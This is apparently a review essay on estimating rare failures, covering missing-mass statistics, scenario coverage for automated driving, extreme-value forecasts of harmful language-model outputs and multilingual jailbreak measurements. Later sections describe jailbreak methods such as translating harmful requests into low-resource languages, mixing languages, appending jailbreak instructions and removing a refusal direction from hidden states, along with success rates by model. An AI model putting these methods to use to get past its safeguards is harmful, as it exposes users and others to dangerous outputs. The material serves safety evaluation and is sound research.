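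A strict guarantee requires far more data. After n encounters, the chance that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n), however common or rare the kinds are. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) takes this bound from earlier work. With 10,000 encounters and a 5% chance of error, ε is 1.7 percentage points, which is more than the estimate itself. Reducing ε to one in a million would require three trillion encounters.

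*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) also notes that such results apply only to the total probability of unseen events. A missing mass of 1.2% does not give the probability of a burst water main in particular. It is not a failure rate either, because a car may cope with most of the new events it meets. If the car fails in one out of 50 such encounters, unseen kinds of events add 0.024 percentage points to its failure rate.

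### What counts as one kind, and as one encounter

The formula treats encounters as independent. Suppose two cars in the fleet film every unusual event and the log counts both recordings. Then no kind of event appears exactly once, so the estimated missing mass drops from 1.2% to zero, although the fleet has seen nothing new. Engineers have to merge duplicates before applying the formula, which is harder when a single storm produces fifty slightly different floods.

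Engineers also have to decide how finely to divide encounters into kinds, because this choice affects the missing mass. It is 100% if they describe each encounter down to the colour of the nearest car, since every encounter is then unique, and zero if they label everything "obstacle".

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measures this effect with body-worn motion sensors. Blind-spot mass is the total probability of all kinds with fewer than τ examples, so it includes kinds seen too rarely to learn from. The researchers divided 1,533 five-second recordings into 14 activities, then into 44 kinds by adding sensor tilt, and then into 78 by adding movement intensity. The estimated blind-spot mass rose as the kinds became finer, even though the recordings stayed the same.

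With an even finer division of another dataset, it reached about 95% for τ = 5. Pal and colleagues got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and they take the match as evidence of a general property of deployed machine learning. The match is more likely a coincidence of how finely they sorted the two datasets, since coarser kinds would have given lower figures. They also calculated their results from each kind's share of the sample, which gives unseen kinds a probability of zero, so their figures leave out the missing mass that the Good-Turing method was designed to estimate.

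For safety work, it is reasonable to count two encounters as the same kind if the car should respond to both in the same way and failing in one would make failing in the other likely. Applying this rule takes judgement, so two engineers may well use the same log and get different estimates of the missing mass, which is the probability that the next encounter will be of a kind not in the log.

### How many kinds are left

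A developer may also want to know the number of unseen kinds. The statistician Anne Chao published a lower limit in 1984, now known as Chao1. If N2 is the number of kinds seen exactly twice, then

unseen kinds ≥ N1² / (2 × N2).

If 120 kinds were seen once and 60 were seen twice, at least 120 others have not been seen. Their combined probability is about 1.2%, so they average at most about one in 10,000 each.

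The limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Suppose the log contains kind i an average of λᵢ times. The chance of never seeing it is e^(−λᵢ), of seeing it once λᵢe^(−λᵢ), and of seeing it twice λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)/2. Adding these up over all kinds gives the expected values of N0, N1 and N2, where N0 is the number of unseen kinds. For these expected values, the inequality gives N1² ≤ N0 × 2N2, with equality when all kinds are equally common.

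Real kinds are not equally common, so the true number can be far above the limit. Suppose there are a million further kinds, each with a probability of one in a billion. They would contribute about ten of the 10,000 encounters, nearly all of different kinds. N1 would rise from 120 to about 130 and the limit from 120 to about 141, while the true number would rise by a million. Chao1 can therefore show that a catalogue is badly incomplete, but a catalogue with a low value may still be missing many kinds.

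### Has every scenario type turned up?

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) uses the "coupon collector's problem", the problem of how many packets of football stickers a collector must buy to complete a set, to decide when a company can stop recording traffic. The method starts with the known scenario types and their frequencies, and adds one hypothetical unseen type, whose probability p the developer chooses. A program then draws scenarios at random until it has drawn every type at least once, and repeats this process many times. The company can stop once it has recorded more scenarios than 95% of the repetitions needed without finding a new type.

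When the imaginary type is much rarer than the rest, it alone determines how many scenarios the company needs. By the rule of three, that number is about 3/p for 95% confidence, where p is the type's share of all scenarios. For a type that makes up one scenario in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000. Hauer and colleagues tried four sets of known types, three of them invented, and got results between 299,330 and 333,595. The higher results are about 11% above the exact figure, and they don't explain why. For 99% confidence, the exact figure is about 460,000.

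This rule allows for only one missing type, but a heavy tail has many. If 1,000 types are missing, each with a probability of one in 100,000, about 50 of them will still be missing after 300,000 scenarios. Having a 95% chance of seeing them all requires about 990,000 scenarios. The developer also has to choose p, which Hauer and colleagues admit is hard to do in advance. A type that occurs once in a million scenarios could be harmless or could kill someone every time, so its frequency alone gives no reason to accept or reject it.

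### Categories made by a program

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the same method to categories that a neural network had found by itself. Their 9,841 training scenarios come from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each scenario lasts three seconds and contains up to nine vehicles. The network compresses each scenario into a short list of numbers and assigns it to the nearest entry in a catalogue that the network builds during training. The table shows how many scenarios a complete dataset would need, at 95% confidence, for three catalogue sizes.

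| Categories in use | Unseen category at 1 in 1,000 | Unseen category at 1 in 10,000 | Unseen category at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The 9,841 scenarios are enough only for the coarsest catalogue and the most common unseen category. Finer catalogues need more data because some of their known categories are themselves very rare. Roßberg and colleagues say this contradicts Hauer and colleagues, who found that the number of categories made no difference. The two studies conflict less than this suggests, because one of Hauer's four sets also contained very rare known types and needed 46,007 scenarios, while the others needed about 3,000. In both studies, the size of the catalogue hardly matters once the unseen category is rarer than all the known ones, as in the last column.

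There are two more serious problems. The network puts every scenario in the nearest existing category, so a new kind of scenario would get an old label and nobody would count it as new. The researchers also balanced their data so that staying in lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common. A category that makes up one in 1,000 of these scenarios may therefore be much rarer or more common on the motorway.

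### Counting tags and measuring curves

Three researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, propose simpler measures, which require engineers to say in advance what they are looking for. The main one in de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, combines scenario categories, such as a cut-in, with tags, such as "truck". If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, then

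coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

summed over every pair of tag and category. Each pair counts in full once it has n examples, and further examples add nothing, so a huge number of ordinary scenes cannot hide an empty pair.

They tested this on highD with 10 categories and 18 tags, which make 180 pairs. Every pair had at least 10 examples, so coverage(10) was 100%. For n = 100, their published counts give about 97%, because nine pairs have fewer than 100 examples. The rarest pair had only 12 examples in more than 200,000 scenarios.

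A second measure is the share of recorded time that falls in at least one category, which was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, no other vehicle was doing anything on the list. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100% without any new recordings. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that a category as broad as "driving on motorway" would do the same.

In earlier work from 2019, de Gelder and other colleagues used continuous quantities, such as speed, instead of kinds. They estimated a probability curve from the recordings and used its expected error to judge whether they had enough data. The error is the squared gap between the estimated and true curves, added up along the whole curve, which makes it a poor guide to rare events. A 1% error where the true curve has a height of 1 adds 0.0001 per unit of width, while missing the curve completely where its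 height is 0.0001 adds only 0.00000001. A developer could therefore reach a very low error with no data from the tail.

### From near misses to crashes

The methods described so far count kinds of situation. Extreme value theory instead uses the severity of each situation to extrapolate from bad events to worse ones that have not happened yet. Civil engineers used it first, to work out what forces a structure must survive over a long period. Åsljung applies it to driving, extrapolating from near misses to crashes.

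Like subset simulation, the method needs a score for how close each situation came to a crash, such as the fraction of its braking capacity that the car needed to avoid one. At 1, the crash is unavoidable. The analyst keeps every situation that scores above some threshold u and fits a curve to them. If λ is the number of these near misses per mile, the estimated crash rate is

λ × [1 + ξ(1 − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

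Here σ sets how quickly near misses become rarer as they become more severe, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the expression becomes λ × e^(−(1 − u)/σ).

Suppose a fleet records 500 near misses above u = 0.5 in a million miles, with σ = 0.05. The estimate then depends heavily on ξ.

| Shape of the tail, ξ | Near misses per crash | Estimated crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | no limit | never |
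| 0 | about 22,000 | one per 44 million miles |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 | one per 2 million miles |

With 500 near misses, the 95% range for ξ extends about 0.09 either side of the estimate, so the data could barely rule out the first or last row. The threshold is also hard to choose, because a low one makes the curve describe mostly mild events and a high one leaves few events to fit.

Åsljung tested the method on 250,000 km driven by people, because he had no automated fleet. A score based on the point where a crash becomes unavoidable gave believable crash rates compared with accident statistics. When he fitted the curve to only the most extreme events, the drivers appeared much safer than average. He attributes this to their training as test drivers, which is plausible, but it means the comparison cannot show which threshold was right. In a simulation, monitoring a fleet after release with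 the same extrapolation stopped unsafe software much sooner than counting crashes would have.

Near misses help estimate the risk of a crash only if that kind of crash also produces near misses. If a car approaches deep water at a steady speed, a score based on how hard it must brake to avoid another vehicle stays low until the car is in the water. Åsljung's studies cover only collisions with other vehicles, and he notes that other failures would need their own scores.

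### Forecasting a language model's worst answers

Language models also have near misses. A model that refuses a harmful request may comply once in 10,000 tries if the user keeps repeating it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for each prompt in a small test, then forecast how high it will be for the worst prompt in a much larger deployment.

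They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, extreme value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail,

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

which is a straight line. Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in n will exceed. In practice, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of one in nine million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 3,000. The natural logarithms are about −16 and −8, so −log p has halved. It should then be 4 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 2 for the worst of 100,000, which are probabilities of about 2% and 14%. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no harmful answer.

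In the main experiment, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested four of Anthropic's 2024 models on samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, then forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce a harmful response. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

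Most of these results concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out every other wording. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, forecasts of whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time were right 75% of the time. Jones and colleagues did not check forecasts for deployments more than a thousand times larger than the test, while popular chatbots answer billions of prompts. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source.

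Later work shows that a forecast can be too low when a small test misses a kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, built a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains none, its ten highest scores come only from ordinary attacks, so the forecast is too low. The same problem occurred with toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' prompts, where the forecast was too low for all 11 models tested, in one example by a factor of about 60.

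Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model so that its worst scores fall where the line predicts. This cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in the password game. A version meant to leave the model almost unchanged cut the error by a factor of 3.2 on the WildChat prompts. This is promising, but the training needs examples of the rare kinds, so it can't help with an attack nobody has thought of.

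*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts on 7,725 prompts, of which 30% served as the test. Forecasting was much easier in this setting because the deployment was only 2.3 times larger than the test and the prompts were 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) avoids extrapolation by searching, in 12 models, for prompts that make the model use extreme amounts of computing and estimating how likely such prompts are. However, these probabilities refer to a mathematical distribution of prompts that the researchers chose, which may differ greatly from what people type.

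Even a good estimate depends on what counts as a failure. A failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures in a billion answers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this calculation with three definitions of failure. The strictest counts only harmful answers, while the broadest also counts gibberish and any failure to refuse.

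### Data from the wrong places

Every method in this section assumes that future encounters will come from the same source as the recorded ones. If a fleet has logged a million encounters in a city and only 100 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated missing mass is only 0.01%. The villages outside the city might have roads and traffic much like the city's, or 30% of their encounters might be of kinds the fleet has never recorded, such as horse-drawn buggies or oncoming pickups on gravel. The estimate is 0.01% in either case because it uses only the city log, and a billion more city encounters would not help to tell the two cases apart.

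If the company moves a tenth of its driving to the second group of villages, the chance that the next encounter is new becomes 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3%, which is 300 times the estimate. Hauer and colleagues similarly warn that more recording in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in mountains. De Gelder and colleagues add that a car must be safe in the conditions it meets, which may differ from those its designers specified.

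Safety data can miss conditions that arise at other times as well as in other places. A summer driving log contains no black ice, and jailbreaks change as attackers learn how a new model responds. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew their test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and their deployment prompts from the other kinds, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

The company can learn more about the villages from 300 encounters recorded there, on different roads and days, than from the million in the city, and recording them costs little compared with driving millions of miles. If 90 of the 300 are of new kinds, it can directly estimate that 30% of village encounters are. If none are new, the true share is probably below 1%.

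## Measured safety gaps between languages

To measure how safe a language model is in a given language, researchers translate a set of harmful requests, send them to the model and calculate the attack success rate, the share that get a harmful answer. Studies define "harmful" differently, which can change the measured rate substantially.

### The first measurements

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on 520 harmful requests machine-translated into 12 languages. Its best-known result, a 79% success rate in low-resource languages, counts a request as successful if it worked in any one of four languages: isiZulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani. Counted the same way, the rate was 22% for four medium-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones.

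The 79% figure combines results from four low-resource languages, while the "under 15%" that later writers often compare it with is for each better-resourced language separately. Taken separately, the low-resource languages range from 16% in Guarani to 53% in isiZulu. The combined figure is a fair measure of the threat from an attacker, who can try all four languages. Most people who write to a chatbot in a low-resource language use only their own, so the average for a single language is more relevant to them. That average was 35% for low-resource languages and about 3% for high-resource ones.

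Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explicitly distinguished between attackers and ordinary speakers in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English requests that native speakers translated into nine languages, and used it to test the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to the plain requests.

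| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Both models were about three times as likely to give an unsafe answer in a low-resource language as in a high-resource one. But each group has only three languages, and Bengali accounts for much of the low-resource average. GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers 28% of the time in Bengali, but averaged about 8% in the other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, which is lower than its rate in the medium-resource group. Although Bengali is rare in the data, it has some 285 million native speakers.

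Deng and colleagues then added a known jailbreak instruction, in English, to every request. GPT-3.5's unsafe rate rose to 72% in English and an average of 81% in the other languages, and GPT-4's rose to 28% and 41%. Switching from English to another language had multiplied GPT-3.5's rate by 16 and GPT-4's by 6 without the jailbreak, but multiplied them by only 1.1 and 1.4 with it. Switching language therefore gave an attacker with a working jailbreak a much smaller relative gain than it gave one without.

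### Small open models in 18 languages

Those models are more than three years old, and plain translation rarely works on current commercial models. It still works on some small open models, which anyone can download and run. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three such models from 2024 (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse), each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It sorted 18 languages into four tiers by the amount of training data available. English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French are in the top tier, and Yoruba, isiZulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guarani and Javanese are in the bottom tier.

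Plain translations of 385 harmful requests succeeded against Llama about 8% of the time on average in the top tier of languages and nearly 80% in the bottom tier. The bottom-tier average was about 55% for Qwen and about 35% for Aya. Ifebi and colleagues also tried three other ways of altering the text, such as mixing languages. Llama mostly refused in 75% of the pairings of a language with an alteration in the second tier, but only 31% in the third. That share fell from 88% to 50% for Qwen and from 75% to 31% for Aya.

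Ifebi and colleagues see a sharp threshold between the second and third tiers, which is a lot to conclude when the third tier has only four languages and one of them, Swahili, is an outlier. Plain translation into Swahili succeeded 95% of the time on Aya and 96% on Qwen, far more often than its tier would suggest.

A bigger problem is that the study counts every answer as a success unless another model classifies it as a refusal. Ifebi and colleagues checked each answer's language, characters and length to discard garbled text, but these checks don't establish whether an answer would help anyone do harm. Llama's 100% success rate in Yoruba therefore means only that no answer was classified as a refusal, and some of those answers may have been fluent but unrelated to the question.

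### Harmful, refused and deflected answers

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted answers into harmful ones, refusals and deflected ones, which neither refuse nor give the requested help, usually because the model has misunderstood. They tested 16 models in English and seven African languages with more than ten million speakers each: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, isiXhosa and Yoruba. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since.

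Averaged over the 16 models, 16% of answers in English were harmful, 78% were refusals and 6% were deflections, meaning answers that missed the point. In the African languages, 17% were harmful, 63% were refusals and 20% were deflections. The models therefore refused less often in the African languages, but mostly because they deflected more. Ten models had a higher harmful rate in the African languages than in English, and six had a lower one.

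This average combines three sets of requests, which hides a much larger gap. The first set is a translation of 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a widely used English test. The second adapts those requests to African settings. The third has 343 requests about local harms, which people in Nigeria wrote in English and native speakers then adapted for each language. The table compares harmful rates for the first and third sets, averaged over all seven African languages.

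| Model | Translated requests: English | Translated requests: African languages | Local requests: English | Local requests: African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 15% | 24% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 32% | 23% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 19% | 22% | 20% |

On the translated requests, DeepSeek's rate rises from zero in English to 19% in the African languages. On the local requests, it is slightly lower in the African languages than in English. Akinode and colleagues conclude that culturally grounded requests expose more failures and that tests based only on translation underestimate the risk. Culturally grounded requests do expose more failures, but the English results show that much of the effect comes from the content of the requests, whatever their language.

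Two features of the test may exaggerate the contrast. The team dropped local requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which raises the rates on those that remain. JailbreakBench has also been public since 2024, so developers may have trained their models on its English requests or close copies. If so, the near-zero English rates show how well the models handle a familiar test, and part of the gap on the translated requests comes from their unfamiliar wording.

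Newer large models do much better on the translated requests, as the drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 shows. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025, gave harmful answers to 58% of the requests in Yoruba and 2% in English, a gap about as wide as GPT-4's in isiZulu in 2023. A newer version can also be less safe than an older one. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though it did not break down these results by language.

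### Why one success rate misleads

A low harmful rate can mean that a model refuses reliably or that it doesn't understand the question. To check their automated results, Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label 250 answers in each of six languages, covering five models and 50 harmful requests. The last column gives the share of answers for which the label from GPT-4.1, the study's automated judge, matched the native speakers' majority label.

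| Language | Refused | Harmful | Deflected | Judge agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 62% | 29% | 9% | 80% |
| Hausa | 43% | 48% | 10% | 70% |
| Chichewa | 36% | 42% | 22% | 66% |
| Yoruba | 27% | 34% | 39% | 61% |
| Igbo | 27% | 22% | 51% | 58% |
| Amharic | 15% | 22% | 63% | 57% |

A low rate of harmful answers does not always mean that a model refused more requests. Amharic and Igbo had the lowest rates of harmful answers in the table, but the models refused only 15% of the requests in Amharic, compared with 62% in Swahili. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in 2023. It gave harmful answers to 29% of requests in Hmong and 53% in isiZulu, but it refused less often in Hmong (5%) than in isiZulu (17%). About two thirds of its Hmong answers were neither harmful nor refusals.

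On the local requests in Amharic, Grok-3 deflected 50% of the time and gave harmful answers 13% of the time. The later Grok-4.3 deflected 27% of the time, but its harmful rate rose to 18%. Most, but not all, of the answers that no longer missed the point became refusals.

The table also shows that the judge is least reliable in the languages where models refuse least. Newer judges agreed with the native speakers only slightly more often, on 70% of all answers for Gemini 3.5 and 68% for Opus 5, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1. The judge's errors may also hide harm. Native speakers labelled 26% of GPT-5.2's answers harmful, while the automated judge labelled 9% harmful on the full test. The 50 requests may have been harder than average, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the native speakers' rate was higher for all five models.

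Poor translation can also lower the measured rate of harmful responses, because a garbled request is hard to comply with. When native speakers replaced machine translation in Marx and Dunaiski's longer conversations, the average harmful rate rose from 60% to 76%. But the speakers also adapted their approach during the conversations, and the English rate rose by 15 points, so translation was not the only cause.

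### Separating the causes

Examiners use item-response modelling to separate the effects of a candidate's ability and the questions' difficulty on the success rate. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) treated language models as the candidates, MultiJail's requests as the questions, and safe answers as correct.

They tested 16 models, most at four levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages, producing about 1.9 million answers. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and most were small or cheap models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results may therefore not apply to the largest models of that period, let alone current ones.

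For request i, model j and language L, the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The first bracket is the model's ability to answer safely, and the second is the difficulty of doing so. The factor α_i measures how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones. Each of the other terms has its own pattern in the data.

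| Term | What it measures | Pattern in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| θ | A model's general safety | One model fails more often in every language |
| δ | A model's own strength or weakness in a language | One model does better or worse in that language, across requests |
| β | The difficulty of a request in English | Most models fail on it in English |
| γ | The difficulty of a language as a whole | Most models fail more often in that language, across requests |
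| τ | The extra difficulty of one request in one language | Most models fail on that request in that language |

An invented example shows why the terms are worth separating. Suppose α is 1 and a model's ability exceeds the difficulty of every English request by a margin of 3, so that 4.7% of its answers are unsafe. In a second language, the margin is 2.5 for nine tenths of the requests and 0.5 for the rest. The unsafe rates for these groups are 7.6% and 37.8%, or 10.6% overall. In a third language, the margin is 2.13 for every request, which also gives an overall unsafe rate of 10.6%. The developer needs to strengthen refusals generally in the third language, but could remove much of the problem in the second by fixing a tenth of the requests.

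Researchers need a fixed point of comparison to estimate the terms, because a language in which every request is slightly harder looks much like one that is harder overall. Zhang and colleagues set γ, δ and τ to zero for English. They also chose as anchors the 40 requests that behaved most similarly across languages, and assumed τ was close to zero for them. For the remaining requests, their method pulls τ towards zero unless the data clearly support another value.

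The method's weak point is its choice of anchors. In simulations that matched the mix of harder and easier requests in the real data, it picked better anchors than chance. But when half of all requests were harder outside English and none were easier, 60% of the anchors it picked were wrong, worse than picking at random. If a language makes most requests harder by different amounts, the model may not divide the added difficulty correctly between γ and τ.

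The formula has no term for comprehension, translation or judging, so Zhang and colleagues checked those separately.

They checked comprehension mainly in the Grok models, where 2.2% of answers showed that the model had not understood the language. Removing these answers changed unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. For GPT-4.1 mini, which they checked for comparison, the share was 0.3% in Javanese and zero in the other languages. *TukaBench* found that 20% of answers in African languages were deflected, but the figures are not directly comparable. The comprehension check counted any engagement with the content as understanding, and a deflected answer can engage with the content and still miss the point. The studies also covered different languages. Swahili, the only African language in both, had the lowest deflection rate according to native speakers' labels.

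Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it had a large effect on a few requests. The most extreme case was a question about stealing a car, which accounts for seven of the 15 highest values of τ. The Bengali translation asked about warming the car up, and the judge marked 57% of the answers unsafe, though some of those models may have just answered an innocent question. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations they rated, even though MultiJail's translations were supposed to be by native speakers. In a further check, GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English requests as mostly harmless. The test can count answering one of these as a failure, even though the model may be behaving well.

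Two of the study's authors checked a sample of 300 answers and agreed with GPT-5.2's safe-or-unsafe verdict on 93% and 97% of them. This is far better than the agreement in *TukaBench*, but the task was easier, with two labels instead of three, and people read machine translations of the answers in most of the languages. The choice of judge still mattered. GPT-4o mini's unsafe rate was 6.6% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 9.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A gap of two or three points between languages could therefore be smaller than the difference between two judges.

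### What remains of the gap

After these checks, not every model was less safe in rarer languages than in English. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including every Grok and DeepSeek one. Many configurations are the same model at different settings, so a more informative count is that English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22% of requests in English and 12% in Bengali. OpenAI's models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier studies would suggest.

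Zhang and colleagues found the same reversal on XSafety, another multilingual test, so it is probably not specific to MultiJail. They have no explanation for it. Da Silva and Westphall tested eight assistants built for Portuguese, Italian, Swedish or Bulgarian in 13 languages, and also found that success depended mostly on the assistant rather than on how different the languages were.

But a gap remains for particular requests, widest in two of the three low-resource languages. Excluding the anchors, 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder to answer safely than in English, even after adjusting for the language's overall difficulty. The share was between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages, including Bengali, the weakest language in Deng and colleagues' 2023 tests. Models also answered less consistently in low-resource languages, so a tester who sends each request once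 may see a refusal where another user sending the same words would get a harmful answer.

Most of the variation in τ is specific to individual requests. Language and type of harm together explain only 8% of it, though the highest values are more common for physical crimes such as theft than for subjects such as discrimination. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme values of τ and found a cultural mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to an American institution or a phrase that sounded less threatening in their language. These mismatches are a plausible explanation for some of the gap, but the sample is small.

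### Attackers and ordinary speakers

An attacker can choose the language and try again after a refusal, so the most relevant measure of misuse is the success rate over many attempts. By that measure, rare languages are not always the attacker's best choice, since a model that understands a language well can also follow a complicated deception in it. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize* (2025), which tested six models in ten languages, reports that high-resource languages were safer with ordinary harmful requests but more vulnerable to adversarial ones.

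*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, cites that study as evidence that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable, but omits half of the study's result. The review narrowed about 1,500 papers to 50 and concluded that models are less safe in low-resource languages and that translated English tests miss many local harms. That conclusion fits most of the evidence, but the review does not combine the measured rates into one estimate, much of the jailbreak research it cites concerns older models, and it covers only studies written in English.

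Results for mixed-language prompts also differ between older and newer models. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work in which mixing languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 40% of the time, and present such prompts as a particular risk in Africa, where many people switch languages within a sentence. Akinode and colleagues tested newer models and found that the average harmful rate fell when they mixed English into the local-language requests. It fell by between 1 and 8 percentage points in all six models for which they compare the two versions, and deflected answers also became less common. The English words seem to have helped these models interpret the requests they were refusing.

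Safety for ordinary speakers needs to be measured differently, because they use their own language, rarely try to get around a refusal, and may be the ones who get hurt. Deng and colleagues give the example of a question about hiding self-harm, which GPT-3.5 answered safely in English and Chinese but unsafely in Thai and Swahili.

Most requests from ordinary people are harmless, and weak comprehension affects those too. *TukaBench* includes 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Claude Opus 4.8 deflected 16% of them in English and 28% on average in six African languages. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corresponding rates were 12% and 39%. An attack success rate would not include these failures.

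Refusal is also only one part of safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, published by the UK's AI Security Institute) analysed eight safety tests across 192 models and found three separate factors, including strictness of refusal and truthfulness. A model can therefore refuse dangerous requests in a language and still give false information in it. Lemofouet and colleagues report that, in Hausa, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B presented toxic local products as safe for people. Asking about those products is not a harmful request, so a test made up of harmful requests would not include the question.

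Most of the developers' reports that Yong and colleagues checked in 2025 did not describe safety work in more than one language. A Hausa speaker choosing among the models they covered would have had to rely on outside researchers for safety results in Hausa, which are often published after the developer has replaced the model.

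## Why safety training carries over unevenly between languages

Most safety training data are in English or Chinese, yet models also refuse many harmful requests in languages that these data barely include. Researchers have offered several explanations for why this transfer is uneven. A model may not understand a request well enough to see the harm, or it may see the harm and still not refuse. The training process may also give it nearly random feedback in some languages. The remedy depends on the cause, since examples of refusals do little to help a model that can't understand the requests.

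### How a harmful request leads to a refusal

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It recalculates the list at every layer of its network, and researchers call the result a hidden state.

To find a refusal direction, they average the hidden states for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. Earlier work on English, which Ifebi and colleagues build on, found that removing this direction from a model's hidden states stops it refusing, while adding the direction makes it refuse harmless requests. In a simplified picture, the model refuses when

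r · h > τ,

where h is the hidden state, r is the refusal direction and τ is a threshold. If a harmful request adds a signal of strength s at an angle φ to the refusal direction, it contributes s × cos φ to the left-hand side.

Suppose the model refuses a request only if the request's signal contributes at least 4. A signal of strength 10 at an angle of 50 degrees contributes 6.4, so the model refuses. If the model barely understood the request, the signal might have a strength of only 5, which at the same angle contributes 3.2, so the model complies. A signal of strength 10 at 70 degrees contributes 3.4, so the model also complies, even though it represents the harm clearly.

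### Requests the model does not understand

Ifebi and colleagues paired their harmful requests with harmless ones of the same structure and length. For each language, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states of the three small models they tested to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

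In the three better-resourced tiers of languages, the probes scored at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. Scores fell in the bottom tier, and in Yoruba and isiZulu they approached 0.5 in the late layers. In Guaraní, harmful and harmless requests were almost indistinguishable at every layer on a different measure. If the hidden states contain so little information about harm, the model has almost no basis for refusing.

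*LSR* (2026), a safety test for West African languages, suggests that safety training may carry over unevenly partly because of how models split text into tokens. A tokenizer built mainly on English can split an ordinary Amharic word into many fragments that carry little meaning on their own.

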